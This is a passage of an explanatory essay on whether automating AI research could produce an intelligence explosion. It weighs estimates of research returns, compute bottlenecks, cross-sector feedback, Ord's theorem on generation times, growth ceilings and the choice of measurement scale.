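If AI did 26% of the research instantly while people did the other 74% at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 90%, research would go ten times as fast. As long as people must do some fixed share of the work at a fixed speed, the pace of research has a limit and cannot blow up.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that capability benchmarks may not reflect how much AI R&D companies have actually automated, or the wider effects of that automation. They propose other metrics to track both.

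A METR study of Anthropic, published in November 2026, provides more direct evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR estimated that AI doing AI research probably accounted for more than half of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further speedup.

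Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares this result with a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" if it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said it might meet the threshold imminently. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

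Whether a doubled pace of research compounds depends on r, and the doubling can occur whether r is above or below 1. Suppose AI doubles the research workforce once, with λ = 1 and r = 0.5. The growth rate doubles immediately, then declines as ideas get harder to find. METR's result therefore supports the view that AI can do a lot of AI research, but learning much about r would require measuring how the pace changes as software improves, while accounting for compute and human effort.

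### Estimates of r

The usual way to estimate r is to use the steady-growth relation, in which r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Eth and Davidson compare the pace of software progress in several areas of AI with growth in the number of researchers.

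For example, Tadepalli cites an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed to train a language model to a given performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, which is a continuous growth rate of 0.99 per year. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have recently grown at about 0.86 per year, or roughly 2.4-fold annually. Dividing the first rate by the second gives r = 1.15. But the 95% interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, and that range alone would put r anywhere from 0.68 to 2.1.

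Other authors fit data from particular fields. The table shows estimates that Tadepalli collects, including some from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) and Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). It also includes a study of computer chess by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024).

| Source | Basis | Central estimate of r | Range |
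|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

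Chan and colleagues build on Ho and Whitfill's work. Dong Jing of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reports that they use historical estimates from three areas of AI, with central values from about 1.2 to 1.9. Their ratio of λ to β, 1.39, is well within Ho and Whitfill's range for computer vision, but that range also includes all values from 0.73 up to 1.

Most of the central estimates are above 1, which favours the second premise, but only one of the fitted ranges excludes values below 1. The estimates also aren't independent, because several of the authors have worked together and most of the estimates compare similar measures of software progress with similar counts of researchers. If the six estimates share an error, together they are not much better evidence than one.

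The numerator is especially hard to estimate. The feedback loop depends on how efficiently AI systems *run*, because that determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can support. Most estimates instead measure how efficiently developers can *train* a model of a given quality. Tadepalli's main source, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), infers running costs from the prices of openly available models that reach a fixed score on a science test. After removing hardware improvements, it finds that efficiency improves by a factor of 3.22 a year. Using this estimate alone would give r = 1.36, but the data cover few models over a short period, so Tadepalli pools it with three estimates based on training.

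One of those three is far lower. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained older model designs with and without individual innovations, then extrapolated the gains to the largest training runs. They accounted for a 6,930-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023, but traced a factor of about 2,700 to changes whose benefits depend on scale. Only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale, a growth rate of 0.09 per year. With the same growth in staff, that makes r about 0.1. If most software progress depends on training runs getting bigger, a loop with fixed compute would lose most of its gains.

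The denominator, growth in the number of researchers, is no more certain. Tadepalli's estimate of it mostly covers the years since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, while some of the efficiency data start in 2012. Headcount also leaves out compute and data, which grew over the same years, so attributing all of the progress to extra researchers overstates their contribution. Ho and Whitfill suggest experiments to separate these effects, such as isolating the contribution of better training data to software gains and assigning compute budgets at random.

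### Whether compute holds the research back

Automated AI researchers need chips both to run and to carry out experiments. If their number grows a thousandfold while the stock of chips stays fixed, most of them may end up waiting for experimental results.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one research input, such as AI labour, can replace another, such as compute. If σ is above 1, enough AI labour can make up for missing compute. If σ is below 1, fixed compute limits how much research gets done, no matter how many AI researchers there are, and the feedback loop of AI improving AI eventually slows. If σ equals 1, extra labour always helps, but by less than it would with more compute.

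Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They found that compute and labour are substitutes in their baseline model, but strong complements in a second model that counts how many experiments a company could run at the scale of the leading systems. These results have opposite implications for an intelligence explosion. The data can't do much to settle the disagreement because there are few observations, as Anthropic and DeepSeek didn't exist for most of the period.

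Ho and Whitfill work through the case σ = 1, giving compute two thirds of the weight and labour one third. Doubling the workforce then multiplies research effort by 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. This divides the effective returns by three, so an explosion would need r above 3, higher than any central estimate in the table. In their figures for AI companies, software efficiency grows at 1.1 per year, compute at 1.3 and labour at 0.85. Research effort therefore grows at about 1.15 per year, which gives r = 0.96. The effective returns to labour alone are a third of that, about 0.32.

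A good reply to this calculation is that software twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers and can also run each experiment on half as much compute. If A multiplies both inputs, research effort is again proportional to A, so the division by three disappears and the threshold goes back to r = 1.

The reply fails if useful experiments have to be about as large as the newest models. Developers tend to use efficiency gains to build more capable systems rather than to reproduce old ones with less compute. A full-scale experiment then needs as much compute as before, and the number a company can run doesn't rise with A. A developer could stop scaling up and study models of a fixed capability, which would need steadily less compute, but it isn't clear how long that would keep producing discoveries useful at the frontier. The disagreement is largely about whether lessons from small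 experiments apply to large models.

Compute is also growing, which matters even if r is below 1. If C grows at a constant rate, A's growth rate settles at r/(1 − r) times C's. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022. If that continued and r were 0.5, fully automated research would make software about 3.3 times as efficient each year. If r were 0.8, the gain would be more than a hundredfold each year. Neither case has a critical time, but the second would be hard to distinguish from an explosion while it was happening.

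### How long r has to stay above 1

A true blow-up requires r to stay above 1 however high efficiency rises, or at least never to fall permanently below 1. A large acceleration requires much less. The tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues describe takes only about nine doublings.

If language models' efficiency doubled every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, it doubled about sixteen times. That is more doublings than a tenfold acceleration needs, and they happened without an obvious collapse in returns, which mildly supports the fourth premise. But training compute grew enormously throughout, and researchers could make some of the gains only once. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data.

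Davidson and Houlden simulated AI progress after full automation, holding compute constant. They conclude that progress over one year could easily average more than three times its recent pace, and possibly more than ten times, but not 30 times without a major paradigm shift. They measure this against overall AI progress, about half of which they attribute to software, so a threefold speed-up means six years of software progress in one year. They caution that the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted".

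Such an acceleration could still matter if returns later fell below 1. Suppose that r drops to 0.9 after the growth rate has risen tenfold, with β still at 1.01. There is then no critical time, and each further doubling of A lowers the growth rate by about 7%. After another thousandfold gain in A, progress would still be about five times as fast as at the start. Li and colleagues note that Chan and colleagues themselves expect physical limits to make ε negative eventually.

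### Blow-up when people still do some tasks

Blow-up does not require the first premise to hold in full. In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over every research task, but blow-up is still possible if the human share shrinks fast enough.

The model treats research as a large collection of tasks that complement each other, so that extra output on one only partly makes up for a shortfall on another. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much work a unit of compute produces on those tasks. As technology A improves, efficiency rises as A^η and the human-only share of tasks shrinks as A^(−μ). With fixed numbers of chips and human researchers, growth blows up exactly when both of these ratios are greater than 1:

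r_E = λη/β

r_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which lies between 0 and 1. The table of estimates reports the efficiency returns, r_E. The capability returns, r_C, indicate whether the human share's constraint on research loosens fast enough as that share shrinks.

If AI's efficiency improves fast enough but its capability doesn't, AI needs fewer resources for the tasks it can already do, but progress is limited by the tasks that still require humans. Fast enough improvement in capability alone helps only for a while, because the same AI workforce has to cover more and more tasks.

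Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the human share from METR's time horizon. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer, and infers how research work is spread over short and long tasks from 96 tasks in METR's test suite. On these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software rather than extra compute.

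The resulting estimates are 3.45 for r_C (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for r_E (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Growth blew up in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs within plausible ranges. Only efficiency fell short in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in 7%. Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not a probability, since it depends on input ranges chosen to span the published evidence.

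The simulations show that measuring the rate of efficiency progress would help most in predicting whether blow-up occurs. Blow-up occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for this rate, but in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether blow-up occurs, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together.

The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, which makes an explosion look easier than it may be. It also leaves out the possibility that AI could become better than the best human researchers at judging what to study, which could make an explosion easier. Using time horizons to determine which research tasks AI can do is a strong assumption, since a short task may require an idea that AI can't produce.

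### Feedback across sectors

AI could improve more than software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes feedback through software, chip technology and chip production. An intelligence explosion might involve feedback through software alone, through software and chip technology, or through all three.

Several loops can produce a blow-up together even if none could do so alone. Suppose AI systems do all the research on both software and chips, with λ = 1 in each field, and the AI workforce equals software efficiency multiplied by hardware performance. Let each doubling of cumulative research effort bring 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.6 doublings of hardware performance. If only one of them improves, growth slows down, because the workforce gains less than one doubling for each doubling of effort. If both improve, the workforce gains 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3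 doublings, and growth blows up. In this simple case, a blow-up requires the two returns ratios to add up to more than 1.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, extends this reasoning to a network of sectors. Better technology in one sector makes research in others more productive. The economy adds another feedback loop, because higher output pays for more research and compute. Together, these effects can offset the diminishing returns within each sector. In their column on the paper, Davidson and colleagues write that whether growth in their model is explosive depends on labour's share of income, how fast returns diminish in technologies such as software and chips, and how many tasks in each sector AI can do.

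If AI automates just 13% of tasks in every sector, that is enough for explosive growth, and 8% doubles the long-run growth rate. Automating hardware research matters especially because its returns have historically diminished much more slowly than those in other sectors. Automating a task in hardware research moves the economy about ten times as far toward explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods.

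The 26% of research work at Anthropic does not show that the economy has already crossed this 13% threshold, because it covers one kind of work at one company, while the 13% covers all sectors. The model also assumes σ = 1, which means that output from tasks AI can do can always substitute to some extent for output from tasks only people can do. This assumption rules out bottlenecks from the human tasks, though Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important. With them, each extra AI worker would add less than the last, and growth would trail off unless AI took over new tasks fast enough.

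Even past the threshold, output may take many decades to reach infinity if the combined feedback is only slightly stronger than diminishing returns. In one of Davidson and colleagues' illustrative calculations, full automation of software research and a small amount of automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years, but that calculation also leaves out the bottlenecks.

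## Feedback delays and ceilings

The growth laws so far assume that every gain in A speeds up research immediately. In practice, people or AI systems have to design, build and test an improvement before it can help with the next one, so AI improves in rounds. Whether growth blows up in finite time depends more on how long the rounds take than on how much each one adds.

### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

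The speed explosion described earlier, with doublings that take two years, one year, six months and so on, simplifies Solomonoff's original model. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the computing power a dollar buys improves at a rate proportional to the number of computer scientists, and that machines of human ability could join them. Let c be the size of this partly artificial community and x the computing power per dollar, both equal to 1 at the start. Then

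dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173c

R is annual spending on artificial researchers. If R = 1, a year's spending at the initial prices would buy as much research ability as the whole human community has. The constant 0.173 is (ln 2)/4, so x would double every four years if c stayed at 1. Once the artificial researchers match the human ones, c is 2 and x doubles every two years.

As computing gets cheaper, the same money buys more researchers, who make computing cheaper again. As a result, c reaches infinity in finite time for any positive level of spending, R. Solomonoff calculated that this takes 4.62 years if R = 1, 11.11 years if R = 0.1 and 21.51 years if R = 0.01. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because computing keeps getting cheaper in the meantime.

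Solomonoff guessed that ten thousand machines with the computing power of a human brain would cost $100 million about forty years later. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, and the equations then reach infinity after about 11 years. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but still expected at least hundredfold growth in those 11 years. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper, since that had always depended on radically new technologies, such as transistors and integrated circuits.

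Blow-up doesn't require anything as dramatic as a doubling of speed in every generation. Suppose every generation of machines takes the same amount of work to design, and the machines of the generation before do that work. If the first design takes two years and the nth generation of designers is n times as fast as the first, the total time in years is

2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …)

This sum is infinite, so there is no blow-up. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, the total is

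2 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) ≈ 3.3

and blow-up comes after 3.3 years. In this second case, the hundredth generation is only 2% faster than the ninety-ninth. The percentage gains dwindle towards zero, but the rounds still get shorter fast enough.

In 1999, Moravec found the same contrast in a continuous model. Growth is exponential if computing power rises in proportion to accumulated knowledge, but it blows up in finite time if computing power rises with the square of knowledge. In 2003, Moravec located the boundary much more precisely, using the chains of logarithms described earlier. In terms of generations, speeding up the nth generation by a factor of n ln n is not enough for a finite-time blow-up, but a factor of n(ln n)² is.

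### Why a fixed generation time prevents blow-up

Ord calls the length of one round the *generation time*, a term borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. A round might consist of designing better chips, making the next model's training more efficient, or fine-tuning an existing model.

Feedback between a microphone and its loudspeaker also happens in rounds. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Steps this short sound like a smooth rise, and a continuous equation describes them well enough. But some rounds of AI improvement take months or years, during which A might otherwise double several times.

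Suppose every round takes one period and adds f(A) to A. If A_n is the level after n rounds, then

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

With f(A) = A² and a starting level of 1, the next five levels are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. After ten rounds, A has 209 digits. The continuous version, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one period, but the version with rounds never does, because only finitely many rounds have finished by any given date and each adds a finite amount.

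A faster-growing f doesn't produce blow-up. If f(A) is e^A, the levels after the first three rounds are about 3.7, 45 and 3 × 10^19, and the fourth has about 14 billion billion digits, but A is still finite then and after every later round. The rounds don't have to be equally long. If each takes at least a week, A can grow no faster than it would if every round took exactly a week, so a minimum round length is enough to prevent blow-up.

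This makes doubling times a poor guide to whether blow-up is coming. In the example with f(A) = A², the average doubling takes 0.18 periods in the fourth round and 0.09 in the fifth, and the doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero because each round contains more doublings than the last. The growth would look hyperbolic to someone who measured only doubling times.

### Ord's theorem

Blow-up is possible again if the generation time itself shrinks towards zero. Ord's theorem states exactly what it takes. If the nth round takes a time T_n and adds a positive amount G_n to A, then A blows up in finite time if and only if

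- T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … is finite, and
- G_1 + G_2 + G_3 + … is infinite.

If the round times sum to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so A is finite at that date. If the gains have a finite sum, A can never rise by more than that sum. If the times have a finite sum S but the gains sum to infinity, A passes any given level after finitely many rounds, all of which finish before S, so S is the critical time.

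Ord calls the condition on the times the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzles about fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time. Two of Ord's examples show that meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other.

In one example, the nth round takes 1/n periods and multiplies A by 2^A. A starts at 1 and reaches 2, 8 and 2,048 in the first three rounds, then about 10^620 in the fourth, which ends after about 2.1 periods. But the total time for all rounds, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, is infinite, so A never becomes infinite in finite time.

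In the other process, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 periods, which is barely shorter, and adds only 1/n to A. The gains shrink, but their sum is infinite, while the round times add up to about 100.6 periods. A therefore blows up, even though it needs 64 periods to gain its first 100. In those 64 periods, the process that never blows up completes more than 10^27 rounds.

Blow-up requires the slope of the curve to become infinite in a finite time. A slope can steepen because the gain is larger or because the same gain takes less time, and a continuous equation doesn't separate the two. When growth happens in rounds, as Ord points out, only shortening the rounds can produce blow-up, and the gain per round doesn't have to increase.

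Superexponential growth always leads to blow-up under a power law with ε > 0. Ord argues that when growth happens in rounds, superexponential growth without blow-up is the default, because generation times are unlikely to come arbitrarily close to zero. This seems sound for any process made of physical steps, but it leaves open how short the rounds could get, and therefore how long the hyperbola might fit.

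A continuous law stops making sense no later than when its doubling time becomes shorter than a round. As a rough illustration, the power law with ε = 0.39 and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months reaches that point after five and a half months if rounds last three months, when A has grown less than threefold. If rounds last one week, it reaches that point after nearly 16 months, when A has grown about 2,000-fold. With such short rounds, the lack of a true critical time might make little practical difference.

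### A fixed delay in continuous research

Research could also make continuous progress while its results take time to reach the AI systems that do the research. In the delayed version of their model, Li and colleagues assume that deployment takes a fixed time D. The difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the current frontier, A(t), but the size of the AI workforce depends on the software of D months ago:

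dA/dt = cA(t)^(1−β) × (kA(t − D))^λ

Here k converts software efficiency into research labour. Substituting B = A^β makes the current level of A disappear from the right-hand side:

dB/dt = βck^λ × B(t − D)^r

where r is the returns ratio λ/β. During the first D months, the right-hand side depends only on levels of B from before the start, which are all finite. B therefore gains only a finite amount in those months. The levels it passes through then determine its growth in the next D months, and so on. B is finite at every date, and so is A, however large r is and however short the delay.

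If r is greater than 1, growth is still superexponential. Once B is very large, most of its value comes from very recent growth, and D months later B is roughly its present value raised to the power r. In the long run, log A is therefore multiplied by r every D months, which makes A a double exponential. With D = 3 months and r = 1.386, log A doubles about every 6.4 months, so A would take about as long to rise from 10^50 to 10^100 as from 10^100 to 10^200.

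Growth takes a while to settle into this pattern. Suppose A is constant until month 0 and then starts growing with the usual initial doubling time of 4.5 months. Without a delay, A reaches infinity at month 16.65. With a three-month delay, solving the equation step by step shows that A has grown only about tenfold by then, slightly less than an exponential with the same initial rate. By month 36 it has grown about 5,000-fold, compared with 256-fold for the exponential, and it passes a millionfold before month 48.

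So a three-month delay can replace a predicted infinite increase with a tenfold one. With a one-week delay, though, log A would eventually double every 15 days. Li and colleagues also prove that a fixed delay prevents blow-up even if ideas arrive at random times. Ord notes that an equation of this kind can still blow up if the delay shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

### Feedback that is almost instantaneous

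Some improvements to AI take seconds because they don't require a training run. An AI agent consists of a trained model and a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model instructions, tools and memory. The agent can rewrite its scaffold and start using the new version immediately.

Li and colleagues' proof doesn't cover a system with an extra feedback channel of this kind. As with the mixture of human and AI research described earlier, adding even a tiny undelayed term cA^(1+ε), with ε > 0, to the slope would make A blow up. Rewriting a scaffold also takes time, so Ord's theorem would still rule out blow-up if each rewrite took at least ten seconds. But that minimum would allow three million rounds a year.

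Ord replies that the fastest loops improve only a tiny part of what makes AI systems good at research. An agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold might find some improvements, but it would probably run out of them soon if the model inside stayed the same. In terms of the theorem, these rounds could take little time in total, but their total gain would also be small. To keep improving, the agent would need a better model, and the loops that produce one take far longer. Ord estimates that designing better pretraining (the main stage of training, mostly on text) takes months and that developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades.

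This reply depends on how AI systems are built. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord contrasts today's AI research with an older picture, associated with Yudkowsky, in which a single program repeatedly rewrites its own source code. In that picture, the fast loop changes everything that makes the program intelligent, so it never has to wait for a slower one. Today, thousands of researchers and AI systems improve models together, and coding is only part of the work. The reply would therefore be weaker if AI developers found a way to make large, lasting improvements to a model without retraining it.

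Developers could also shorten the slow loops. Software that is twice as efficient could train an equally capable model in half the time, so efficiency gains can reduce the generation time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a software feedback loop that would accelerate if training took no time. It tentatively concludes that with retraining, progress would still accelerate, but somewhat more slowly.

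A simulation in the same research note suggests a larger delay. Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the initial training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30 days. In the 100-day case, the explosion lasts more than 10 months unless the parameters are very extreme. The theoretical analysis gives a smaller slowdown because it assumes training runs have already become very short by the time the simulation starts.

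Forethought and Ord disagree less than they seem to. Forethought's result is about acceleration, which can continue for a long time without a finite-time blow-up. Ord accepts that training times could shorten for a while but expects them to reach a minimum. The length of that minimum is an empirical question, and Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

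### Ceilings on the level of A

Even if rounds could become arbitrarily short, the gains would have to go on forever for A to blow up. Many growing quantities instead follow an S-shaped curve. The standard equation for one is the logistic:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

When A is far below K, the second term is tiny and growth is almost exponential. The curve is steepest at half of K, then flattens towards K.

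Ord applies the same kind of damping to any growth law f(A):

dA/dt = f(A) − f(A)²/K

This curve levels off where f(A) = K. If f(A) = A² and K is one million, the ceiling on A is 1,000. Starting from A = 1, the damped curve passes 900 after 1.0004 periods, while the undamped hyperbola reaches infinity after exactly 1. The damped curve is steepest at A ≈ 707, about 0.0005 periods before the hyperbola reaches infinity. Almost all of the slowdown happens within a very short interval that would be very hard to anticipate.

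The ceiling could be lower than perfect intelligence. Ord lists several possibilities, including the best possible silicon chip and the best possible neural network, either of which might fall far short of what other designs could achieve. An AI system might also become so large or complex that it gets harder to improve, long before it is optimal. Resources could limit growth too, because the solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars and expanding beyond it would be slow. Different intelligence explosions could therefore stop at different levels, and the resulting systems would not necessarily be close to omniscient.

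Training data is a more immediate candidate for a ceiling. Some skills depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, and developers now rely on human experts for much of their best data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* says that this source will run out once AI surpasses people, and that progress will slow as a result. But it argues that AI systems can make better data than people can, as they already do through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. That argument is strongest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. A data ceiling still seems plausible for the many skills without such a check.

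### Limits on how fast A can grow

A limit could instead apply to the slope, dA/dt, which would eventually make the curve a straight line, or to the growth rate, (dA/dt)/A, which would eventually make it an exponential.

These limits have very different consequences. The table again uses ε = 0.39 and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. After 15 months, the growth rate is ten times its initial value and A has grown 367-fold. From then on, the slope (second row) or the growth rate (third row) stays at its month-15 value. The last row has a ceiling of 1,000 times the starting level.

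| Limit | Curve after the limit applies | Gain in A by month 24 | Time to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | hyperbola | infinite | 16.6 months |
| on the growth rate | exponential | about 400 million times | 20 months |
| on the slope | straight line | about 5,500 times | about 149 years |
| on the level | plateau | at most 1,000 times | never |

Limiting the growth rate removes the critical time but delays a millionfold gain by less than four months, while limiting the slope at the same moment delays it by more than a century.

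Ord thinks the most likely source of such limits is a minimum generation time. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth depends on how much each round adds. If every round adds the same amount, growth is linear. If every round improves A by the same percentage, growth is exponential, which Ord considers quite plausible. If the percentage gains keep rising, growth is still superexponential, as in the example that went from 1 to 3,263,442 in five rounds.

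### From human speed to a plateau

Ord combines these limits into a possible course for an intelligence explosion. At first, people do all the research, and A grows exponentially at human speed. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes superexponential. Once the generation time can't fall any further, A grows exponentially again, but much faster, at machine speed. Eventually A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

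For example, suppose every round of research improves A by 10%. While people do the research, a round takes six months, so A grows by 21% a year. Then AI begins to take over, and each round takes 10% less time than the one before. If that continued forever, infinitely many rounds would fit into 60 months, and A would blow up. But if no round can take less than a week, the rounds reach that limit after about 58 months, when A has grown only 19-fold.

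From then on, A grows by 10% a week, or more than 140-fold a year. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, A gets close to it a little over two years later. At month 60, when the hyperbola would become infinite, A is less than 50 times its starting level. Nearly all of the growth, measured in multiples, happens during the fast exponential phase.

The transitions between phases would probably be smoother than this. Ord notes that the growth rate would rise more and more slowly as rounds approached their minimum length, so a simple superexponential law might fit only the earlier part of the acceleration. The phases also depend on the generation time reaching its minimum before A nears its ceiling. If the ceiling is low, there may be no exponential phase at machine speed.

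### How fast growth can be without blow-up

The acceleration may also be modest, or never happen. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord says an explosion is credible but that progress will probably flatten instead, even if AI can replace the full range of human research skills.

In their Forethought study simulating progress after full automation, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance of a software intelligence explosion compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of it compressing more than ten years. These are guesses, but they show how much acceleration people take seriously without assuming that anything becomes infinite.

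Growth can cause problems without being superexponential. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, A(t) would become A(10t). Exponential growth would remain exponential, but each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. Ord worries that society would then have little time to learn from the failures of weaker systems before much stronger ones arrived. One company's lead over another could also grow quickly. A company that is one year behind normally stays about one year behind, but if only the leader's research became ten times as fast, the gap after another year would be ten years of progress at the old pace.

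## What the diverging quantity measures

What would happen at a critical time depends on what A measures. Many people would like it to stand for intelligence itself, but Ord describes two obstacles. First, researchers don't agree on what intelligence is. Some equate it with a wide range of capabilities, while the AI researcher François Chollet argues that it is how efficiently a system learns new ones. Second, even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems by intelligence, the ranking wouldn't determine how far apart they are, which is needed to define a growth curve.

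### Linear on one scale, exponential on another

Chess ratings show how much the choice of scale matters. In the Bradley–Terry model, every player has a strength, and the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. The Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of that strength, scaled so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

Suppose the best chess programs gain 50 Elo points a year. Their ratings grow linearly, but each 50-point gain multiplies a program's strength by 10^(50/400), or about 1.33, so strength grows exponentially and doubles every 2.4 years. Ord notes that papers sometimes contrast chess with other fields because chess programs improve "only" linearly. The same game results could also be described as exponential improvement, and it is unclear which description is better.

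### What a change of scale can remove

Taking logarithms turns exponential growth into linear growth, and double exponential growth into ordinary exponential growth. So whether growth counts as superexponential depends on the scale used to measure the quantity. A finite-time blow-up is harder to remove by changing the scale, because if a quantity passes every finite level, so does its logarithm.

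The table shows three growth curves on their original scale, on a logarithmic scale, and on the bounded scale 1 − 1/A, which maps values of A from 1 to infinity to the range from 0 to 1.

| A | ln A | 1 − 1/A |
|---|---|---|
| exponential, e^t | t, a straight line | approaches 1 but never reaches it |
| double exponential, e^(e^t) | e^t, an exponential | approaches 1 but never reaches it |
| hyperbola, 10/(10 − t) | infinite at t = 10 | t/10, which reaches 1 at t = 10 |

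Taking the logarithm doesn't change the critical time, since relabelling the vertical axis can't change when a system reaches a given level. If B = ln A and A follows the power law, then the slope of B is ce^(εB). Integrating 1/(ce^(εB)) from B's starting value to infinity gives 1/(εcA0^ε), as before. Ord calls two measures "similar" if whenever either one grows without bound, the other does too. A modeller looking for a blow-up doesn't need to decide which of two similar measures is more natural.

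The excess exponent is less robust. Measuring A² instead of A reduces an ε of 0.39 to 0.195 and doubles the growth rate g, so the critical time, 1/(εg), does not change. Tadepalli faces this problem because the level of technology in Jones's equation has no natural units. Squaring it would halve β and the exponents that link technology to efficiency and capability. Data can't determine these values separately, but the returns ratios r_E and r_C are the same on either scale.

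On the bounded scale, the hyperbola becomes a straight line that reaches 1. Some real measures of AI are related to each other in this way.

### Time between failures

Engineers often measure reliability by the mean time between failures. Suppose an AI system works through one-hour tasks and gets 90% of them right. It fails once every ten tasks on average, so its mean time between failures is 10 hours. Now suppose its success rate rises by one percentage point a month.

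| Month | Tasks correct | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 hours |
| 5 | 95% | 20 hours |
| 9 | 99% | 100 hours |
| 9.9 | 99.9% | 1,000 hours |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The last column is again the hyperbola 10/(10 − t), in units of ten hours. The percentage correct rises at a constant rate, and the last column blows up only because it is calculated by dividing by a failure rate that falls to zero.

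If the failure rate instead halved every month, the time between failures would double every month and the system would never reach 100% reliability. Many systems never do, as Ord says, but reaching it is not paradoxical.

Ord calls this kind of infinity a *coordinate singularity*, a term from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's mathematical description of a black hole, published in 1916, had a singularity at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that this singularity was an artefact of how the equations labelled positions. The singularity at the centre, however, is an *essential singularity*, because no change of coordinates removes it. In the reliability example, the infinity at month 10 results from the choice of coordinates.

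But every blow-up has a bounded scale, because 1 − 1/A reaches 1 whenever A reaches infinity, so finding one doesn't show that a singularity is harmless. A better test is whether a system could be in the state at the end of the scale. An AI that makes no mistakes on some kind of task is possible. But if A is the number of AI researchers running on a fixed stock of chips, then 1/A is the share of the chips that each one uses, and at t* that share would have to be zero, which is impossible.

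When Tadepalli's model blows up, the share of research tasks that AI can do reaches 100% at the critical time t*, which is possible, but the amount of work each chip can do becomes infinite at the same moment. Describing t* as the date when automation is complete would leave out the infinite work per chip, which is impossible.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizon is among the most widely used measures of AI capability, and it resembles a mean time between failures. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password, and one of the longest, at eight hours, is making a program that backtests financial trades run about thirty times faster.

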